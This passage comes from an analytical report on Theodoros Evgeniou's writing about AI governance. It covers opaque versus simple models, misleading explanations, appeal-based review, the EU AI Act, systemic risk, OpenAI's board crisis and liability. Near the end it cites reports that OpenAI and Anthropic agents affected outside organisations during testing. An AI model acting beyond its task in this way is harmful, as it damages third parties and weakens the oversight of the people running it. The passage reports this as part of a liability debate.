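If the opaque model scored 0.90 and the simple one 0.88, for instance, the cost would be about 2%.

The best opaque model won on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). On the other 28, a simple model did as well or better. The gap was small for most datasets and very large for a few. Opaque models tended to gain most when a straight line could not separate the two outcomes, and less when the data were noisy.

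The researchers also trained simple models on the best opaque model's predictions instead of the original outcomes. On the 62 datasets where opaque models had performed better, these simple models on average beat those trained on the outcomes, perhaps because the opaque model had filtered out noise. On the other 28 datasets, the two kinds of simple model did not differ significantly.

The results apply only to tables, and the authors expected larger gaps for images and text. The opaque models did not include gradient-boosted trees, which are often the strongest method for tables, so the true gap may be larger. But seven elements is a strict limit, and a bank's analysts could probably follow a somewhat larger model.

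In 2023 Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens presented the study to managers with what looks like the opposite result. According to INSEAD's summary of their article, a company could use a more explainable model 70% of the time without sacrificing accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* gives the figure as almost 70% of the datasets. In the 2022 paper, the opaque model performed better on nearly the same percentage of datasets. The managers' version may count small losses as no loss, which would fit the finding that most gaps were small, but neither article explains the difference. It is safer to conclude that opaque models usually perform better on tabular data, and usually by a small margin. That still supports the practical advice to try a simple model first and use an opaque one only if the gain is worth it.

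The two lines of work mostly agree, favouring interpretable models where fairness is at issue and accepting opaque ones for images. They disagree about what to do once a company has chosen an opaque model. INSEAD Knowledge suggests building a simple proxy to explain it approximately, and adds that better understanding can build trust. The *Science* paper had called the apparent benefit of such explanations "fool's gold". There is no conflict if the company uses the proxy itself to make decisions, because the explanation then describes how those decisions are actually made.

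In 2025 Evgeniou, Martens and Goethals returned to the question with 14 other researchers in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). They call explanations vital but warn of an "illusion of accountability". In one of their examples, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, stayed longer in her job and asked for less. This is true of the model, but the bank does not tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

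Unlike in ersatz understanding, the explanation here describes the model correctly, but the bank has picked the one that suits it. A regulator would need access to the model to find the explanations the bank left out. Martens and colleagues support proposals to make developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance. They also think some explanations are a waste of money. A card company that paid one cent to explain each of 100 million transactions a day would spend $1 million daily, mostly on telling customers why it had not suspected them of fraud.

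### Human review on appeal

*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023), which Evgeniou co-wrote, proposes that the AI should decide first and a human expert should review the decision only if someone appeals. In many current systems a person checks every output, which is slow and expensive. These checks can also make decisions worse, because human judges are less consistent than algorithms and may bring in biased information.

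An appeal can also bring up facts the model wasn't given. An algorithm that ranks patients for a kidney may sensibly factor in the distance between donor and recipient, but a reviewer could see that a patient in Hawaii, where organs take unusually long to arrive, deserves an exception.

The proposed appeals process borrows several features from American courts. Reviewers should overturn only clear errors on questions such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs a second look, because the AI may be the better judge. They should consider afresh any claim that the model is unfair. A central team could collect appeals from many hospitals and notice patterns that no single case would show. For example, one well-known algorithm recommended fewer resources for Black patients who were just as ill, because it used patients' past health costs to estimate their needs. Fees could deter frivolous appeals,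 while free assistants could help poorer patients make good ones.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing such designs. An appeal also depends on someone noticing a mistake, and if the AI wrongly classifies a scan as clear, the patient has no reason to appeal. The scheme is better suited to allocating organs or hospital beds, because people know when they have been refused, and Cohen and colleagues consider it particularly useful there. Even so, refused patients need some idea of the reasons to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, so appeals do not remove the need for explanations.

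### How these positions compare with the Act

Evgeniou does not appear to have published an article-by-article assessment of the EU AI Act, so the comparisons below are this report's analysis, not his claims.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every output, although two people must confirm a match for most remote biometric identification. A company could therefore combine appeals with lighter supervision, but appeals alone would probably not be enough, because they come after the decision. The proposal is closer to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have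 a human step in.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to learn what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Neither article clearly requires what the 2021 *Science* paper warned against, which is explaining a model with a second one that imitates it. Martens, Evgeniou and colleagues write that credit scoring and recruitment call for better explanations than targeted advertising does, and that such differences of context underlie the Act's risk-based approach.

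Candelon and his co-authors ask managers to weigh the stakes of each decision, whereas the Act mostly assigns risk tiers using lists of uses. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that this means important parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. A harmless tool that finds duplicate records can fall into a high-risk category because of the sector it serves, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. Ebers also objects that the Act does not weigh benefits separately against risks. The EU's medical device rules let a manufacturer show that the benefits of an opaque device outweigh its risks. Evgeniou's argument for accurate but opaque diagnostic tools depends on whether the Act allows the same, which is unclear.

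Ebers's criticism only partly supports the op-ed's case-by-case method. A company that judges its own stakes has a reason to rate them low, and a fixed list makes that harder. Ebers also holds that fundamental rights do not come in degrees that a regulator can weigh against other goods. The op-ed suggests balancing some unfair outcomes against greater accuracy, but on Ebers's view a company cannot simply do this if the unfairness amounts to unlawful discrimination.

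Ebers also complains that the Act defines AI so broadly that predictable software can face the same duties as systems that are much harder to control. A company that follows the advice to prefer simple models, and ranks job applicants with a seven-leaf decision tree instead of a neural network, may therefore gain little legal relief. Ebers thinks regulators could reduce this problem by interpreting words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" in proportion to the risk.

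The Act's rules on monitoring after sale come closest to what Evgeniou and his co-authors had wanted since 2019. Article 72, which was Article 61 in the draft, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. It applies to both locked and adaptive algorithms. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them and, where relevant, inform the provider. But Article 72 is narrower than the system view, because it is mainly about whether the system still complies with the Act and does not expressly cover how staff respond to the output.

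Article 43(4) requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, and the 2019 *Science* paper had recommended that regulators put less weight on those. The Act also makes monitoring compulsory, which answers much of that objection. Article 43(4) does not cover drift in an unmodified product, so only the monitoring under Article 72 is likely to detect it.

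## 2023–2026: generative AI, systemic risk and international rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring thousands of people had signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful AI. In 2023 Evgeniou and his co-authors turned from single products to the larger problem of how to control technology that a few companies build and people in every country use. Their articles on this problem are short opinion pieces with much less evidence than the medical papers. Evgeniou wrote several of them with Ludo Van der Heyden, an INSEAD professor of corporate governance.

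### Shared values before shared rules

In *Without Shared Values and Goals, Tech Regulations Won't Work*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, Evgeniou and Van der Heyden argue that regulatory harmonisation, the aligning of different countries' rules, is "not only illusory, it may in fact be dangerous" among powers with very different aims. Harmonisation is usually well regarded because it makes trade easier and products safer.

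They think it is illusory because a country can copy a law without copying its spirit. Companies lobby for terms that suit them, and enforcement varies from place to place. Bankers have repeatedly found ways to hide risks from regulators whose aims they do not share. The danger is that a country might adopt its partners' rules to attract trade and investment, drop those rules once it is powerful enough, and then exploit its partners' dependence. The authors name no country that has done this.

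They want governments to agree on goals and values before writing rules, perhaps through new global organisations for technology. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of well-chosen goals and the OECD AI Principles as an example of values. They reject a pause as the answer, even though they rank AI second only to climate change as a threat to human survival.

Evgeniou and Van der Heyden (2023) published a milder version, *Does tech harmonisation strike the right chord?*, in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National on 1 June 2023. They leave out the sentence about illusion and danger, allow governments to examine goals and values "at least simultaneously" with calls for common rules, and suggest a UN agency as one place to do so. This version is easier to defend because negotiators often find out what they agree on by trying to draft something.

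The OECD AI Principles are an awkward example for the argument. The United States and the EU both adhere to them, and China and Russia were among the G20 countries that endorsed a version of them in 2019. In 2023, the United States was relying on voluntary promises and blocking sales of advanced chips to China, while the EU was negotiating a binding law. Agreement on such general values had not brought the rules closer together. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden could reply that they ask for commitment as well as agreement, but they don't explain how to tell the two apart in advance.

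The Digital Services Act is also weak evidence. The authors find it unsurprising that all EU countries adopted it, given its widely shared goals, but EU regulations apply in every member state whether or not that state's government voted for them.

Shared goals may also matter more than shared values in international agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union had few political values in common, but they agreed to limit nuclear weapons because neither wanted a nuclear war. A narrow agreement on AI, such as one to warn other governments about a dangerous failure, might also need only a shared goal.

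### Lessons from finance

Two months after the National article, Evgeniou and Van der Heyden wrote *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* for INSEAD Knowledge with François Candelon, D. Martinez and P. Nathanial. They use "systemic risk" in its ordinary sense of a failure that spreads, as in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which began with risky American mortgages. They argue that AI resembles finance because both depend on opaque mathematical models. The executives who use these models understand little about them, and boards and regulators understand even less.

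The first lesson is that self-regulation is necessary but not enough. Seven American AI companies had just agreed on voluntary commitments at the White House. The authors can think of hardly any successful self-regulation in tech, except perhaps in Japanese gaming. They add that the system may fail even if every company manages its own risks properly. They therefore want regulators and independent auditors to oversee companies.

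Inside each company, AI experts would have independent authority to judge whether a use is appropriate, and a watchdog board would have "real independence and teeth". Governments could require licences, as they do for banks and drugs, or impose stricter legal liability on companies. The most important companies might have to build backups for critical infrastructure, meet standards for explaining their AI, and undergo stress tests and red teaming, in which experts attack a product as a malicious user would. The authors also call for continuous monitoring, which Evgeniou had recommended for medical algorithms since 2019.

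The authors acknowledge the main limit of the comparison, which is that banks have data on many past crises and AI has no such history. They therefore warn against copying the "riskometers" used in finance. The lack of data also affects their proposal for stress tests. A bank supervisor can ask what would happen if house prices fell by 30%, but the authors suggest no equivalent scenario for an AI company.

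They also expect AI to need a framework based more on principles than on detailed rules, because the technology changes so fast, and they want tech companies to help design it. They do not discuss the experience of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which championed principles-based regulation before the 2008 crisis. In 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that the approach does not work with people who have no principles. Another difficulty has since emerged with the EU AI Act, whose high-risk requirements are fairly general. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the detailed standards were late. Evgeniou and Van der Heyden had also written in June that companies lobby for terms that suit them, and there is an obvious risk that the largest ones would do the same if asked to help write the principles.

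The two articles are also hard to reconcile on international rules. The August article calls "some consistency and homogeneity of policies" across countries necessary, partly to stop companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. It does not say that countries must share values first. The two positions would be compatible if governments already shared the goal of avoiding a global collapse, so that common rules for emergencies were possible while wider harmonisation was not, but neither article makes this argument. The August article also has three additional authors, so the difference does not show that Evgeniou had changed his mind. If countries did wait for agreement on values, companies could keep exploiting differences between their rules in the meantime, and the June article offers no remedy.

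### Thirty days for banks and one day for AI

The August article puts the quickest response time in finance at 30 days and asks for one day at most in a serious AI crisis. The 30 days come from a rule called the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%

If €10 billion more would flow out of a bank than into it during a bad month, for example, the bank must hold at least €10 billion in cash or assets that it can sell quickly. The rule sets how long a bank should be able to survive without help, but the authorities can act much sooner than that. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening the US authorities had promised to protect all its depositors. A week later, the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS over a weekend.

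The authors partly acknowledge this. Elsewhere in the article, they describe the 30 days as a period that banks must survive while governments coordinate, and they note that regulators quickly contained the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. So their contrast with AI does not hold as stated. An AI failure could well spread faster than a bank run, but they give no evidence for one day in particular.

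The banking rule suggests a different requirement for AI. A hospital or power company that depends on a model could have to show that it can operate for a set time if the model fails or its provider withdraws it. The longer that time is, the less it matters whether regulators respond within a day. The authors propose backups for critical infrastructure, which is close to this requirement, but they do not connect the two.

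### Whether size measures risk

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were too small for the US Federal Reserve's strictest supervision, yet their failure threatened other banks. The authors conclude in their August paper that size alone is a poor measure of risk. They write that a large company may supply the language model while a small one uses it in a way that endangers critical infrastructure.

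The EU AI Act starts from a measure of size. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it. A common estimate of the computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are pieces of words. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same text would probably be about equally capable, but its result is 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

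By early 2026 the threshold covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the website Inhumain. Providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents, among other duties. The August article recommended similar requirements for the largest companies.

Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. It can change the threshold too, and may need to as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. The small company in the authors' example falls under a different part of the Act, because the list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act therefore does not rely on size alone, but it is less well suited to cases where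 hundreds of companies use the same model for individually low-risk tasks and those tasks all stop at the same time.

### OpenAI's board and the internal watchdog

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days while most of the directors left. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, by Evgeniou, Y. Lechelle and Van der Heyden in INSEAD Knowledge, blames how the founders had set up the company more than the board's decision. A single board governed both a non-profit and the profit-making company inside it, with one mission for both. Three founders sat on that board and had fallen out. The company's charter also committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

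The authors would have given the profit-making company its own mission and board. They also doubt that any six people have the range of experience needed to decide how fast and how safely AI should develop. They write that those decisions belong at the level of the industry, governments or international bodies. This supports the August article's case for outside oversight.

The OpenAI episode is less encouraging about internal watchdogs. The board used its formal power to remove the chief executive, but gave way after Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff. The authors mention the offer as a source of employees' power, but do not discuss what it means for the watchdog Evgeniou had proposed three months earlier. Formal independence may give a watchdog little power if the staff and the main investor can leave together. An outside regulator does not have that problem, at least not in the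 same form.

### Generative AI on online platforms

Evgeniou wrote about harmful content in INSEAD Knowledge's *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI* with Jeff Dunn and Alice Hunsberger, who manage trust and safety at large online platforms. They write that a pause might bring short-term relief, but that competition between companies and between countries makes it impractical as a long-term solution. Such competition is also an obstacle to most of the international rules that Evgeniou supports.

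They would rather manage the risks with methods that platforms already use. Red teams can look for weaknesses before release. Platforms can share digital fingerprints of illegal images so that other companies can find and remove copies. AI can also help moderators by summarising the news behind a post or flagging likely abuse. The authors think letting AI write a platform's policies is dangerous, or at best imprecise, and they want people involved in moderation decisions.

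They call human involvement a "relatively simple" solution, which is doubtful given how much content AI can produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a million posts are illegal. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

950 correct flags + 9,990 false alarms = 10,940 posts to review

Fewer than 9% of the flagged posts are illegal, and moderators have to read all of them to find out which. If AI increases the number of posts tenfold, moderators will have ten times as much work. Evgeniou's other proposal from 2023, in which people review an AI's decision only on appeal, would need fewer reviewers but would miss illegal posts that nobody reports. Tremau, which sells moderation software, has a commercial interest in how platforms handle this work.

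### Values, data and AI agents

From 2024, Evgeniou's articles for managers treat responsible AI more as a way to compete. In an extract from the *Harvard Business Review* article *Bring Human Values to AI* (2024), published by the BCG Henderson Institute, he and his co-authors call aligning AI with human values "not just a regulatory requirement but a product differentiator". In a companion piece in *Fortune*, *Your AI products' values and behaviors could make or break your business*, Candelon, Abernethy and colleagues (2024) advise companies to decide whose values count, check that their suppliers share them, and collect human feedback on how products behave. They again recommend an independent internal watchdog, and they want companies to record unexpected behaviour after release, as drug companies do with side effects.

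However, markets can reward only what customers can check. The article cites, for example, OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the previous model to respond to improper requests, but few buyers could have repeated that comparison. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect other people. A company that buys software to screen job applicants may never hear from those it wrongly rejects. The case for outside oversight therefore remains, and the article doesn't contradict it.

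*How AI can enable cross-border data sharing in a fragmenting world* (Candelon, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a practical answer to the 2023 argument about harmonisation. Evgeniou wrote it with co-authors including Ke Rong of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They report that restrictions on data flows more than doubled worldwide between 2017 and 2021, and they expect governments to keep protecting their citizens' data. They propose separate rules for different kinds of data instead of asking countries to remove the restrictions.

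Banks in two countries could, for example, improve their fraud detection without exchanging customer records. They might share a model's weights (the numbers it has learned) or synthetic data (invented customers with the same patterns as real ones). Hospitals could share embeddings, which represent records as lists of numbers. Regulators often treat all of these like raw data, which the authors think is too strict.

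This would let governments cooperate without first agreeing on values. The privacy benefit is less certain than the examples suggest. The paper claims that banks could share model data and synthetic data without exposing sensitive information about their customers, but researchers have reconstructed short texts from their embeddings almost word for word, and a model's weights can contain pieces of its training data. A regulator would still have to test each case.

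By 2025 Evgeniou was writing about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Humans, machines, and the rise of AI coworkers* (2025), Candelon, Evgeniou and three co-authors from Boston Consulting Group advise managers to teach staff when to trust an agent and when to challenge it. They add that managers may also need to restrict the more autonomous agents until people are used to them. The article does not discuss who is legally responsible when an agent makes a costly mistake.

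### Competitiveness and the missing verdict on the AI Act

In the August 2023 article, Evgeniou and his co-authors had warned that regulation can cost too much. They said stricter rules had arguably made EU banks less profitable than American ones, and that Europe could fall behind in AI in the same way. They added that this was "not a call for weakening regulation" but for designing it better. The banking evidence is weak, since years of very low interest rates and a divided European market also reduced profits.

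*Europe's second chance on AI* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge, *Fortune*, March 2026) is mainly about competitiveness. The authors expect the next wave of AI to be in factories, laboratories and hospitals, where Europe is strong. American start-ups received about 74% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2024, and European start-ups about 12%. The authors think Europe could win more than 25% of the next market if it gets better at turning research into companies. They count responsible governance and the rule of law among Europe's possible advantages and do not name regulation as the bottleneck.

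*Fortune* gives 22% as the EU's share of citations in AI research, but INSEAD Knowledge's *Europe's Historic Second Chance*, a shorter version, gives it as the EU's share of journal articles, so the figure needs checking. Evgeniou and Thomas Ramge co-founded eurx.ai, an initiative for European AI start-ups, so they have an interest in persuading investors. *Fortune* discloses this.

Neither version mentions the EU AI Act, although four months earlier the Commission had made a controversial proposal to delay it. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that the proposal amounted to "deregulate to accelerate" and that consumers would bear the consequences. INSEAD's *Europe's AI Opportunity* (2026) announced an online talk with Evgeniou for 15 June 2026, the day before Parliament approved the delay, but the advertised subject was how Europe could build stronger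 AI capabilities.

Evgeniou appears not to have published an opinion on the final Act or its postponement. He may have given one in Greek, or in person at events such as the Delphi Economic Forum, a Greek policy conference that has listed him as a speaker. His earlier articles do not make clear what he would think. His concern about European competitiveness could be a reason to support the delay, but his case for outside oversight and continuous monitoring could be a reason to oppose it.

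### Liability for harm

The August 2023 article includes "stricter corporate legal liabilities" in a list of possible models. It does not specify whether a victim should have to prove that the company was at fault, or how a court should divide responsibility between the developer of an AI model and the business that uses it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, addressed the first of these points. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but their claims would have been easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. This would have helped people who cannot see how a model works. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement.

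A revised EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product, is about to close part of the gap. It is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unfair refusal of a loan or a job.

Incidents with AI agents have revived the argument. In the October podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) says the Commission is looking into reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic affected outside organisations during testing. Harm during testing is a difficult case for product liability, because the company may not yet have put anything on the market. Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, have pointed to gaps in the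 law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

The Act lets regulators fine a company, but a fine does not compensate the victim, so the members of Parliament have the better argument on that point. Evgeniou does not seem to have commented on the withdrawal or the new campaign. Stricter liability would be consistent with the 2023 article, but the comparison with banking shows the limits of liability. A company that causes a systemic failure may go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage, which is why governments make banks hold reserves in advance.
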